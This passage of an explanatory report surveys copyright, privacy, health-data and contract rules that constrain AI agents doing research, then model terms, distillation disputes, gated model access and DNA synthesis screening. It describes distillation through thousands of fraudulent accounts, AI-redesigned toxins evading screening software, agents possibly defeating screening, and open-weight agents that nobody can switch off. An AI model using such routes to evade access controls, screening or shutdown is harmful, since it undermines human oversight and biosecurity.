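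Another dispute is whether courts should count lost licence fees as market harm. Both Californian judges refused to count fees that authors might have charged for training, since owners are entitled to those fees only if the training isn't fair use. In a brief supporting the plaintiffs suing OpenAI in New York, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues that licensing markets for training now exist and that courts should count harm to them. It cites *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), in which an appeals court held that an oil company's scientist had infringed copyright by photocopying journal articles for his files, partly because the company could have bought a licence.

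*Texaco* is an awkward precedent for autonomous research because an agent that saves articles to consult later does roughly what the scientist in that case did, and for the purpose that journals already serve. In the United States, a company may therefore have a better defence for training a model on an article than for keeping the article in an agent's reference library.

### Bought and pirated copies

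Alsup ruled separately on the two ways Anthropic had acquired books. He held that scanning the millions of print books it had bought was fair use. He held that fair use did not cover the permanent collection of millions of books it had downloaded from the pirate libraries LibGen and PiLiMi, and those claims went on towards trial, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) reported. Chhabria gave piracy less weight and considered the downloads together with the training they were for. A developer that relies on pirated files therefore cannot count on the training to excuse the download.

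Anthropic settled before trial for $1.5 billion. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, July 20, 2026) covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each, four times the usual statutory minimum of $750. Rights holders had claimed 91.3% of the works by April. The settlement includes only books whose owners had registered them with the US Copyright Office in time. In return, the owners gave up claims over past copying and training, but not over Claude's outputs or anything Anthropic did from August 25, 2025.

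The settlement pays for past conduct and gives Anthropic no licence for future training. It does not require the company to withdraw or retrain its models. It seems unlikely to have slowed Anthropic's research much, though a smaller developer could not have afforded it.

Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that the judge cut the fees for the authors' lawyers to about $101.5 million, and that two groups of other lawyers appealed in August because they were excluded from the fees. On August 31 a class member filed a broader appeal, objecting to the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books. That appeal could delay payments if the court accepts it. About 100 authors and publishers had left the settlement and sued Anthropic separately.

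Buying books has not ended the litigation either. According to PayAuthors' *231 authors file four parallel suits against Meta over Llama and Muse* (2026), 231 authors sued Meta in October, alleging that it downloaded pirated books and that in 2025 it bought and scanned print books to train its Muse Spark model. If the scanning allegation is true, Meta used much the same method that Alsup approved, but his ruling does not bind other judges.

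### Cases still open

No one has appealed on fair use in *Kadrey* so far, and the parties settled *Bartz* before an appeals court could review Alsup's reasoning. The only appellate ruling on AI training therefore concerns a search engine that its owner closed in 2021 because of the cost of the lawsuit, according to Brinsa.

In March 2025, Judge Eumi Lee denied music publishers an injunction against Anthropic in their lawsuit over song lyrics. She said the publishers were asking her to define a licensing market while fair use was still unsettled, Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters. At a hearing on October 21, 2026, she seemed open to the idea that "mash-up" lyrics written by Claude could be fair use, according to *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* (Law360). Nine days later, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and said she could not get clear answers about the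 outputs at issue, according to *'I Can't Get An Answer'* (Law360). In the New York litigation against OpenAI, the final written arguments on fair use were due on November 6, according to *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026).

Academic publishers have brought the lawsuits that matter most for scientific research. Elsevier, Cengage and Hachette sued Google in July over millions of books and articles allegedly used for its Gemini models (MediaPost, *Hachette, Elsevier Sue Google, Claiming It Used Their Content*, 2026). Their class action against Meta is now formally related to *Kadrey* (PayAuthors, *Judge Chhabria rules the publishers' transferred suit against Meta is related*, 2026). A settlement in that case could let Meta train on Elsevier's content under licence, and Hochstrasser's *Researchers don't want any settlement between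 Meta and Elsevier* (2026) reports opposition from researchers. Scientists often sign their copyright over to the publisher, so they may have no say in such a deal.

### The European exceptions

The European Union wrote specific rules instead. Its 2019 Copyright Directive has two exceptions for text and data mining.

Article 3 lets research organisations (such as universities) and cultural heritage institutions (such as libraries and museums) copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access, which means a subscription, an open-access licence or free availability online. They may also keep the copies securely to verify their results. A research organisation must be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or serve a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. It may work with a company and use the company's tools, but it does not qualify if a company with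 decisive influence over it gets preferential access to the results.

Article 4 of the EU's Copyright Directive lets anyone mine works, including for profit, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that right. For online material, the reservation must be machine-readable, for example in a page's metadata, the site's terms or robots.txt. ITIF's *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI* notes that complying with these opt-outs is mandatory in the EU but voluntary in the United States. The EU's AI Act also requires companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for respecting opt-outs.

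German courts have tested both exceptions. LAION, a non-profit, assembled a dataset of links to almost six billion images with descriptions, and a photographer sued because it had downloaded one of his pictures to build it. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in 2024 under the research exception, although companies also use the dataset, and an appeals court upheld the result in December 2025. The website's terms prohibited automated copying, but they were written in ordinary English, and the appeals court did not accept that this was machine-readable with the technology of 2021. AI agents can now read such terms easily, so copyright owners have a good argument that ordinary English counts as machine-readable today.

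### Britain and Singapore

Britain has had a narrower exception since 2014, under section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed a commercial exception with an opt-out, then retreated from it after writers and musicians objected. A British AI company therefore needs a licence to mine journals in Britain, or has to do the copying elsewhere. In the *Getty* case, Getty dropped its claim about training when it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain.

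Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 is much more permissive. Section 244 allows copying for computational data analysis, commercial or not, and copyright owners cannot opt out. Users still need lawful access, so anyone who gets round a paywall cannot rely on the exception. They may share the copies only to verify results or for joint research.

| Exception | Who may use it | For profit? | Can the owner opt out? | Can a contract forbid it? |
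|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 3 | Research organisations, heritage institutions | Generally no | No | No |
| EU Article 4 | Anyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UK section 29A | Anyone | No | No | No |
| Singapore section 244 | Anyone | Yes | No | No |

### Contracts and paid crawling

A copyright licence gives permission to copy, so a developer whose copying is fair use doesn't need one. But if the developer has agreed by contract not to mine a database, mining it can be a breach even if copyright law would have allowed it. Some US courts have held that federal copyright law overrides contract claims that merely duplicate it, but publishers' negotiated subscriptions are much harder to challenge on this ground than terms posted on a public website.

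Subscriptions commonly limit use to named groups of people and forbid systematic downloading. Many newer ones also restrict what subscribers may do with AI tools. An agent that clicks "I agree" can probably bind its developer to such terms. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did.

Publishers can also charge agents by the page. According to ITIF, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, has experimented with a system that notifies AI crawlers when content requires a paid licence. It uses a web status code that has long been neglected, 402 ("Payment Required"). In principle an agent could pay immediately and continue if its developer had given it a budget, though the licence might allow reading but not training. Engineers are also working on standard signals that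 would let a website, for example, allow search engines but refuse AI training.

A paywall adds a further legal obstacle in the United States, because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, regardless of how the text will be used.

### Open-source code

Research agents often copy code. Open-source licences allow this on certain conditions, and in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) a US appeals court confirmed that owners can enforce those conditions through copyright. The MIT licence requires little more than keeping the copyright notice in copies. The GNU General Public License (GPL) requires anyone who distributes a program containing GPL code to offer the program's source code on the same terms.

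Most of the GPL's duties apply only when software is distributed. A developer can let thousands of agents modify GPL software for internal experiments without publishing anything, so the licence hardly restricts research inside a company. The Affero version of the GPL also covers modified software that outside users reach over a network, but usually not purely internal tools. Problems arise later if an agent has pasted GPL code into a product that the company wants to sell.

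A public code repository without a licence gives no general permission to copy, and some datasets and research programs carry terms that exclude commercial use. An agent working for a company therefore has to check that its use of a file is licensed, even if anyone can download it. It remains unsettled whether a model trained on GPL code is itself subject to the GPL. If the training is fair use, the developer did not need the licence, so its conditions probably do not apply.

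### A safe harbour for public data

ITIF, a US think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, proposes a safe harbour that would legally protect AI developers if they respect machine-readable opt-outs and filter sensitive personal information from their training data. It argues that restrictive rules push AI development to more permissive countries, and notes that US organisations produced 40 notable models in 2025, compared with three from EU organisations. This is weak evidence about the effect of data rules, because the United States also has far more investment and computing power. ITIF itself says only that the gap may partly reflect access to data.

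The proposal would give developers more certainty than four-factor litigation does, and smaller ones would probably benefit most. It would also bring US practice closer to Article 4, since a developer that ignored an opt-out would lose the protection. But it covers publicly available data, so it would do little for an agent that needs articles behind a paywall.

### An agent asks for 100,000 articles

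Suppose an agent has to extract the results of catalyst experiments from 100,000 chemistry articles and train a small model on them. It should first separate the open-access papers from the rest. If 40,000 carry a Creative Commons licence that requires only attribution, the agent can download those immediately and record their authors. The other 60,000 are behind paywalls.

If a professor at a US university wants an AI agent to analyse journal articles in bulk, the library's subscription may already cover the articles. The professor has a fairly strong fair use argument for non-commercial analysis, but the subscription probably forbids bulk downloading, and the publisher can cut off access without proving infringement. In 2015 Elsevier had Tilburg University stop Chris Hartgerink, a statistician who was downloading psychology papers in bulk to check them for errors. The professor would do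 better to ask the library for text-mining rights and use the publisher's own download interface. If the agent runs on an AI company's servers, the library must also check whether the subscription allows articles to be sent there.

A company's subscription usually covers reading by employees, and *Texaco* makes it risky to build a permanent library from it. The company can buy a mining licence from the publishers or through an agency such as the Copyright Clearance Center. At a typical single-article price of around $35, the 60,000 papers would cost $2.1 million, though a bulk licence should be cheaper. If the company used pirated copies instead, and every article were registered in time and counted as a separate work, minimum statutory damages would be $45 million, and a settlement at Anthropic's rate would cost $180 million. The agent also should not use an employee's old university login.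 According to Brinsa, the Third Circuit said that ROSS's attempt to access Westlaw with a law firm's credentials counted against ROSS, to the extent that good faith matters to fair use.

A Dutch university with the same subscription could use Article 3. The publisher couldn't opt out, and any clause forbidding the mining would be unenforceable. The publisher could still slow the downloads, but only as much as needed to protect its servers. The university could keep the articles to verify the results, and could use a company's agent to do the mining. An AI developer's own laboratory in Amsterdam would normally have to rely on Article 4 instead, and the publisher could stop it by reserving its rights on its website.

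## Personal data: privacy law and controlled health records

Privacy law protects the people described in a text, whoever owns the copyright, so a research agent with a publisher's licence to copy a collection of patient interviews may still have no right to use it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is probably the most demanding of the general privacy laws that AI developers face. It covers organisations based in the EU and many outside it, including those that offer services to people there. Most duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data.

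The maximum fine for a controller is €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators must show intent or negligence, but in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) the EU Court of Justice held that managers need not have known about the violation. A developer therefore has less protection than under hacking law when nobody at the company noticed what its agents did.

### One dataset, six gates

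Suppose a company in Paris has an AI agent collect posts from an open patients' forum to study the side effects of migraine drugs. Under the GDPR, this work must meet up to six conditions.

The law applies only to personal data, which is data about a living person whom somebody could identify. A username may be enough to identify someone. Replacing names with codes only pseudonymises the data, because anyone with the key can reverse it. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), an EU agency had passed coded comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors to a consulting firm that had no key. Under the Court of Justice's approach, whether coded data is personal depends on who holds it. Chiara (2025) calls this a relative approach in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*.

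The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, follows the Court in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The law firm Sidley explains in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) that the same dataset can be personal for one party and anonymous for another. This could work against AI developers, because a company with thousands of agents that can search the web and compare writing styles has better means of identifying a forum user than a small laboratory does.

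If the posts are personal data, the company needs a legal basis to process them. It can't realistically ask 50,000 forum users for consent, so it would probably rely on legitimate interest. It would then have to show that its aim is lawful, that it needs the data for that aim, and that the users' interests do not outweigh its own. In its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), the EDPB accepts that research can be a legitimate interest even if it is commercial, and that this interest often carries significant weight.

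The third requirement is a compatible purpose. Patients wrote the posts to get advice, and the GDPR normally forbids a new use that is incompatible with the original one. It presumes that scientific research is compatible, so if the forum's owner gives the posts to the company for research, neither has to run the usual compatibility test, although both still need a legal basis.

The posts also concern health, which the GDPR treats as sensitive along with genetics, religion, political opinions and several other subjects. Using sensitive data requires a further exception, and legitimate interest is not one. Explicit consent or an EU or national law authorising the research would work. Another exception covers information that people have manifestly made public about themselves. It may cover a woman's public post about her own migraines but would not cover her post about her husband's.

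If the agent's model runs on a US company's servers, sending it the posts is usually a transfer out of the EU, even if the original files stay in Paris. The company sending the posts can rely on the EU–US Data Privacy Framework if the American recipient has joined it, or on standard contract terms that the European Commission has approved. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, but the challenger appealed.

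The last constraint arises when someone asks the company to erase their data. Deleting posts from a dataset is easy, but removing one person's influence from a trained model is hard without retraining it. In an opinion on AI models, the EDPB (2024) said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that regulators must judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance that anyone could extract personal data from it, by attacking it or asking it questions, is insignificant.

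The answer also affects what happens to a model after unlawful training. If the model still contains personal data and the same company keeps using it, regulators decide the consequences case by case, according to Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. If the company has made the model anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect its later operation (EDPB slides, 2025). Regulators can impose fines or temporary limits and, in the extreme case, order a company to erase the model (Velli, 2024). It is unclear what would then happen to newer models trained on its outputs.

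In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used this remedy against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had misled customers about how it used their pictures. The FTC made the company delete face-recognition models it had built from those pictures.

### What counts as scientific research

Article 89 of the GDPR sets conditions on the research exceptions. A controller must use anonymised data if the research can be done that way, pseudonymised data if not, and directly identifying data only where strictly necessary. A controller that meets these conditions can keep data for longer and refuse erasure requests that would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. National laws can also limit people's rights to see their data or object to its use.

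The EDPB's draft guidelines set out six factors for deciding what counts as research. The work should follow a systematic method, meet the field's ethical standards, and produce results that others can check. It should also be independent, aim to add to society's knowledge, and be able to contribute something new. A project that meets all six factors presumably qualifies. If it misses some, the people responsible for it have to justify calling it research. The EDPB's example of a qualifying project is an AI start-up that studies bias in generative models with a university, submits to ethical review and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. A shop that analyses its customers' purchases for marketing does not qualify.

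An AI developer's internal research falls between these two. If agents test a new training method on user data and the company keeps the result secret, the research may be rigorous, but it contributes little to general knowledge. The EDPB allows some secrecy to protect trade secrets, but a developer that publishes nothing and only wants a better product would probably have trouble claiming the exceptions.

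The independence factor also makes it hard to run a project without people. The EDPB expects the researchers who use the data to have academic or scientific qualifications, or to work under someone who does. An AI agent cannot hold such qualifications, so a qualified person has to supervise it. Unesco Chair E2S, an ethics group at the University of Toulouse, suggested in its response that the guidelines cover the use of AI in preparing research, for example to generate synthetic data.

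To keep personal data for the longer storage period, a controller must name an area of research and explain roughly how it expects to use the data. Citing "scientific research" in general is not enough. A developer that stores all its agent logs in case they are useful for a future model would not meet this standard.

### The Digital Omnibus in December 2026

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening several of these rules in its Digital Omnibus package. The part that delays deadlines under the EU's AI Act has been in force since July 2026, but the part on personal data is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on October 21.

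*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the text in detail. A new Article 88bis would state that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, as many already do on disputed legal grounds. Training data could contain sensitive data only incidentally. A company that found some would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, stop it from appearing in outputs. An agent that deliberately collected posts about migraines would not qualify for this exception. Another new article would confirm that pseudonymised data is not personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people concerned.

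Opinions differ on how much Article 88bis would change. In *AI* (2026), the Austrian privacy group noyb calls it "digital expropriation" and argues that it would automatically put companies' interests above people's rights, even for decades-old chats. Cornelißen thinks the balancing test would remain, because the new article refers to the provision on legitimate interest, which includes that test. This seems the better reading of the text, but noyb may be right that companies would find the test much easier to pass.

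White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. France and Poland had welcomed keeping the definition in comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026). During the talks, the Council's presidency also proposed a legal definition of scientific research, based partly on the EDPB's factors.

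The outcome is hard to predict. In April the member states opposed an article allowing AI training on the basis of legitimate interest, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but in October they backed a version of it. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the October text, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The European Parliament was due to settle its position in February 2027, but Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found its political groups still far apart. By December 7 the Parliament had paused its talks because of a split in its largest group, the centre-right EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish business lobby Svenskt Näringsliv. The existing GDPR applies until the Parliament and the member states agree.

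### Training on user conversations

The most useful personal data for improving models is probably what users type into them. Conversations contain the tasks people bring, the model's failures, and often the user's corrections. The developer already has them on its own servers, so the law on access hardly matters. The main restrictions are privacy law and the developer's own promises.

Those promises differ between consumers and businesses. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both had policies that let them train on consumer conversations unless the user opted out. Anthropic introduced its policy in August 2025; before then, it did not train on most consumer chats. It asked users to confirm their choice using a switch that was on by default. Anthropic could keep new and resumed conversations for five years if users left the switch on, or 30 days if they turned it off. OpenAI deleted most chats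 within 30 days of a user's request.

Business customers and programmers who connect to the models directly had the opposite default, and their data wasn't used for training unless they agreed. A developer usually handles a business customer's data as a processor, acting on the customer's behalf, and under the GDPR it can't simply reuse that data for its own purposes. The developer therefore loses some of the best material, such as long coding sessions inside other companies. It can still study its own employees' sessions, although employment and privacy law may limit how.

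In the EU, an opt-out satisfies the GDPR only if the developer has a legal basis other than consent, because consent requires an active choice and leaving a default setting on does not count. Developers therefore rely on legitimate interest. In May 2025 an appeals court in Cologne, Germany, refused to stop Meta from relying on it to train AI on adults' public posts. Training on private conversations is harder to justify, because people may not expect a company to reuse them and often tell chatbots about their health. Conversations also contain information about friends and colleagues who were never offered the opt-out.

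The United States has no general federal privacy law, but companies must keep the privacy promises they make. The FTC warned in 2024 that quietly changing a privacy policy to use existing data for AI could be unfair or deceptive. Courts can also override a deletion policy. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit. The duty to save new logs ended that September. Preserving logs for a lawsuit does not give a company permission to train on them.

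Opt-outs probably affect which people the data represents more than they reduce the number of conversations available. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can lose many of them and still have more conversations than most experiments need. A strict requirement for opt-in consent would have a larger effect, since few people are likely to look for a setting that mainly benefits the company.

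### Applying for health and genetic data

Research agents in medicine depend heavily on data that other people control. In the United States, hospitals can release records fairly freely after removing 18 kinds of identifier or having an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small. These records often lack the dates and places that researchers need, and more detailed versions are usually available only through controlled access.

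The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs one of the largest such systems, dbGaP, which holds genetic data linked to people's traits and illnesses. A senior researcher describes the project and names the colleagues who will use the data, and an official signs for the institution. A committee then checks whether the project fits the participants' consent, which may cover any health research or only research on one disease. The data-use agreement forbids users to identify participants or pass the data on, so entering the data into a public chatbot would be a breach.

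In 2025 the NIH told approved users not to share generative AI models trained on controlled genomic data, or keep them after the project ends, because such models could leak the data. The rule would prevent a developer from improving a general model with controlled genomes and then selling it. PhysioNet, which distributes intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, forbids users to send records to outside AI services that might keep or review them. Each user must also complete a course in research ethics.

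Other US rules depend on the recipient's country. Since April 2025 the NIH has refused access to its controlled repositories to institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. A Justice Department rule that took effect the same month also covers private companies. It restricts deals that give these countries, or people and companies linked to them, access to bulk data about Americans, which means genomes from more than 100 people or health records from more than 10,000. Unlike the GDPR, the rule applies even to anonymised data. A US company could violate the rule by letting an agent send 200 American genomes to a model hosted by a Chinese firm, but running a Chinese open-weight model on the company's own servers doesn't send data to anyone else.

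### Secure environments and the European Health Data Space

Many repositories no longer send out copies of records. Researchers log in to a secure processing environment, a closed computer system where they can analyse the records but not download them. They may take out only results that do not reveal anybody's data. OpenSAFELY, which gives researchers access to English GP records, goes further. Researchers write their code on dummy data, the system runs it on the real records, and trained staff check the results before release. This suits AI agents well, because an agent can write and debug the code without seeing a patient's record.

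The EU has adopted a similar model. The European Health Data Space regulation came into force in March 2025, and its rules on reusing records for research will apply to most kinds of data from March 2029 and to genetic data from 2031. Each country will have an access body that issues permits. Permits can cover health research and the training and testing of AI, including by companies, but not advertising or setting insurance premiums. Patients can opt out.

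The secure environments must restrict access to the people listed in the permit, each with an individual account. An agent therefore cannot itself be a user, though a listed researcher may be able to run one as software. The model would have to run inside the environment, because each request to an outside server would carry patient data. At present this usually means installing an open-weight model, and a developer of closed models may not want to put its best model on someone else's computers.

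### How long approval takes

Approval can be quick for a well-organised repository. *A Mechanism for Controlled Access to GWAS Data* (Ramos et al., 2013) examined the committee that handled access requests for six genetic studies in dbGaP. The committee approved 749 of the 945 requests it received up to 2011, and the median time from receipt to approval fell from 14 days in 2007 to 8 days in 2011. These figures are old and exclude the time applicants spent preparing their requests.

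Projects that combine several sources can take far longer. *The Road to Hell Is Paved with Good Intentions* (Taylor et al., 2021) describes a British study of congenital heart disease that linked national audits with hospital and other records. The team needed two and a half years to get its data. Much of the work was giving similar information to different organisations in different formats. An agent could do that quickly, but it could not have made the committees meet sooner. This was a single project, and perhaps an unusually difficult one.

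The NIH's *All of Us* programme approves researchers rather than individual projects, so someone who already has access can start a new study without another committee review. For agents that generate many hypotheses, avoiding repeated reviews probably matters more than how long the first approval takes.

### An agent asks for hospital records

Suppose that in 2029 a company in Amsterdam wants an agent to predict which heart patients will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The company needs records from five Dutch hospitals and applies for access under the European Health Data Space.

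| Step | What the agent can do | Named human needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Find suitable records | Search the public catalogue | No |
| Apply for a permit | Draft the purpose, data list and safeguards | Yes, the researchers who will have access |
| Ethics review, if Dutch law requires it | Answer routine questions | Yes, committee members |
| Decision on the permit | Nothing | Yes, officials of the access body |
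| Delivery of the records | Prepare and test code on synthetic data | Yes, hospital and access-body staff |
| Entry to the secure environment | Run as approved software | Yes, a listed researcher |
| Analysis | Clean data, train models, compare results | No, but a listed researcher is responsible |
| Release of results | Prepare tables and explain them | Usually, a trained checker |

The access body has three months to decide on a complete application. The hospitals then have up to three months to supply the records, and the access body has two more months to prepare them, so the agent might wait eight months for data it could analyse in a day. The law also allows extensions.

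Inside the environment, the agent may run hundreds of analyses overnight without asking anyone. If it needs a field that the permit does not cover, such as patients' postcodes, a researcher has to apply to change the permit. The agent must also not work out who the patients are, even to check for duplicate records, because the regulation forbids users from re-identifying people.

A checker would probably approve a table showing that 18% of 4,000 patients returned within a month. The checker would probably block a row describing two patients over 95 with a rare condition at one small hospital, because someone who knew them might recognise them. The trained prediction model is harder to assess, since it may have memorised individual records. If the checker can't rule that out, the company can export the statistics and the code but not the model.

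## Conditions on using models, software and laboratory tools

Besides data, a research team needs a model to act as its agent. Few organisations can train a good one, so most pay a developer for access or download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published. Either way, they accept the developer's terms, some of which deal directly with research on AI.

### Terms against building a competitor

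OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers from using their services to develop competing models. A start-up that trains a general chatbot on a million of Claude's answers clearly breaks this rule. A hospital that uses such answers to train a small program for sorting X-ray reports is probably not developing a competing model. Many cases are less clear. For example, if a start-up has Claude write the training code for its own language model but never trains on Claude's text, Anthropic could still argue that the start-up is using the service to build a competitor. On that reading, the terms would cover much of the work in autonomous AI research.

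In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude's coding tool in breach of the terms. OpenAI replied that companies routinely test one another's models, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarks and safety tests. Losing Claude probably didn't slow OpenAI much, because it had its own coding models.

A developer's terms do not bind the developer, so Anthropic can use Claude to build the next Claude, and OpenAI can do the same with its own models. The companies closest to recursive self-improvement therefore lose little, but a university or start-up without a frontier model may be unable to use the best research agents to develop a rival system without breaking a contract. If these clauses affect the pace of AI research at all, they probably do so by widening the leaders' advantage.

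Suppliers also restrict access by country. Anthropic prohibits the use of its services in China because of "legal, regulatory, and security risks", according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026). Since September 2025 it has also refused companies that are more than half owned by firms from countries where it prohibits use, wherever those companies operate.

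### The disputes over distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The disputes are about distilling another developer's model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a legitimate method and notes that frontier developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions.

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. On February 23, 2026, Anthropic made a more detailed accusation against DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, alleging that they had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which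 a busy programmer could easily reach, so none of the accounts may have looked suspicious on its own.

None of the three companies had responded when the trade site TechInformed published its report. The evidence comes from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't check. Anthropic's complaint is also a little awkward because the company trained Claude on books without asking their authors, and Fortune (2026) asked how to distinguish theft from standard industry practice.

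Suppliers can do most against distillation without going to court. They can close accounts, limit how much each customer may ask, demand proof of identity and hide the model's detailed reasoning. The legal remedies are weaker:

- As with website terms, a contract claim may fail against a laboratory that never accepted the contract, such as one that trains on a public collection of Claude's answers. Even a supplier that wins in a US court will find it hard to collect damages from a company in China.
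- Copyright offers little help. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) a US appeals court held that a copyrighted work needs a human author, and developers' terms usually give customers whatever rights exist in the outputs.
- US trade-secret law permits reverse engineering but treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret. False accounts would therefore strengthen a supplier's claim, though it would still have to show that answers it sells to millions of people reveal a secret.

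No widely reported judgment has enforced a clause on competing models against a company that trained one. For now, providers seem to use the clauses mainly as grounds for closing accounts, and the clauses probably deter law-abiding companies more than the ones Anthropic accused.

### Licences for open-weight models

Once a laboratory has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can rely only on the licence to control its use, because closing an account would not cut off the laboratory's access.

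DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025 under the permissive MIT licence and expressly allowed others to distil it. Meta's licences for its Llama models are stricter. A company with more than 700 million monthly users needs Meta's permission to use them, and anyone who trains another model on Llama's outputs and distributes it must begin the new model's name with "Llama". Until July 2024, Meta banned such training.

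Scientific models can carry similar terms. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. Google DeepMind lets researchers use the model's parameters only for non-commercial work and forbids them to train similar models on its predictions. An agent at a drug company therefore has to use another model, such as Boltz-2, which is openly licensed and makes similar predictions.

It is unclear whether copyright protects model parameters, since a training program produces them automatically. If it does not, a copy that is passed on several times could end up with no conditions on its use. Researchers who want an agent that nobody can switch off or restrict can therefore get one, if they accept a model some months behind the best.

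### Models for approved users only

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills. Anthropic had at first considered the model too dangerous to release, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). It released a public version with safeguards less than three months after the preview (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the two models launched that June, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as identical except for the limits on Fable's users.

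Anthropic has kept this arrangement for the current versions, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2. Anyone can pay to use Fable, but organisations working in cybersecurity or the life sciences must apply to a verification programme for the fuller capabilities. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* states that, for users outside the programme, an older model, Opus 4.8, usually answers cybersecurity questions that the safeguards flag. Flagged biology questions go to Opus 5.

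A person chatting with Fable may hardly notice the switch to a weaker model, but it matters more for an agent on a long project. An agent studying how a virus enters cells might plan an experiment with Fable and then analyse the result with the weaker model, making the quality of its work uneven in ways that are hard to trace. Programmers who connect to Fable directly have to set up the fallback themselves, and an agent whose programmer forgot would presumably get a refusal. Harmless work has also triggered the safeguards, and Anthropic revised those on Fable 5 to substantially reduce false positives in biology.

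Fable 5.2 seems to perform only slightly worse than Mythos 5.2 on science in general, scoring 74.6% against 75.3% on a benchmark of scientific tasks for agents. However, an average over many fields could hide a much larger loss in virology. Fable also retains data for 30 days by default, which could breach a laboratory's terms for holding patient records unless the laboratory qualifies for an exemption.

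Anthropic does not restrict AI research in this way. It advertises Fable for research in which an agent measures a machine-learning system, changes something and measures again. Laboratories must verify their identity before redesigning a toxin, but need only a subscription to work on making training more efficient, subject to the terms on competing models.

The access restriction is company policy, so Anthropic can change it at any time. A rejected applicant generally has no right to appeal to anyone outside the company.

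### How a supplier checks an order for DNA

An agent doing AI research can do nearly all of its work on a computer, but an agent doing biology research eventually needs physical material. To get new genes, it usually designs a sequence and sends it to a synthesis company, which makes the DNA and ships it. Careful companies check both the customer and the sequence.

Suppose a university's agent orders DNA for 200 variants of an enzyme that breaks down plastic. The company first checks that the account holders, the university and a named researcher, exist and have a plausible reason to buy DNA. At this stage, it makes little difference whether a person or an agent filled in the order form.

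Software then compares the order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. Under the 2024 US framework, the software checked stretches of 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, and this length was due to fall to 50 in October 2026, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). An enzyme for plastic should match nothing on the list, so the order can go through without anyone reading it. If one variant resembles part of a toxin, a specialist at the company will ask what it is for. The agent could draft an answer, but the answer needs to come from a person whose identity and employer the company can verify.

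A determined buyer can evade these checks in several ways. When Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus in an FBI-approved test, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. In 2025, Microsoft researchers used AI to redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The software's makers then released patches that raised detection of the designs most likely to work to about 97%.

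Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that new ways to assemble genomes from short pieces have made gene-length screening insufficient by itself, and that AI agents may defeat many current protocols unless developers patch them. They acknowledge that DNA screening may become less robust than they had hoped. This admission is somewhat more credible because all three work for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that has promoted such screening for years.

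### Which screening rules bind in December 2026

| Place | Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
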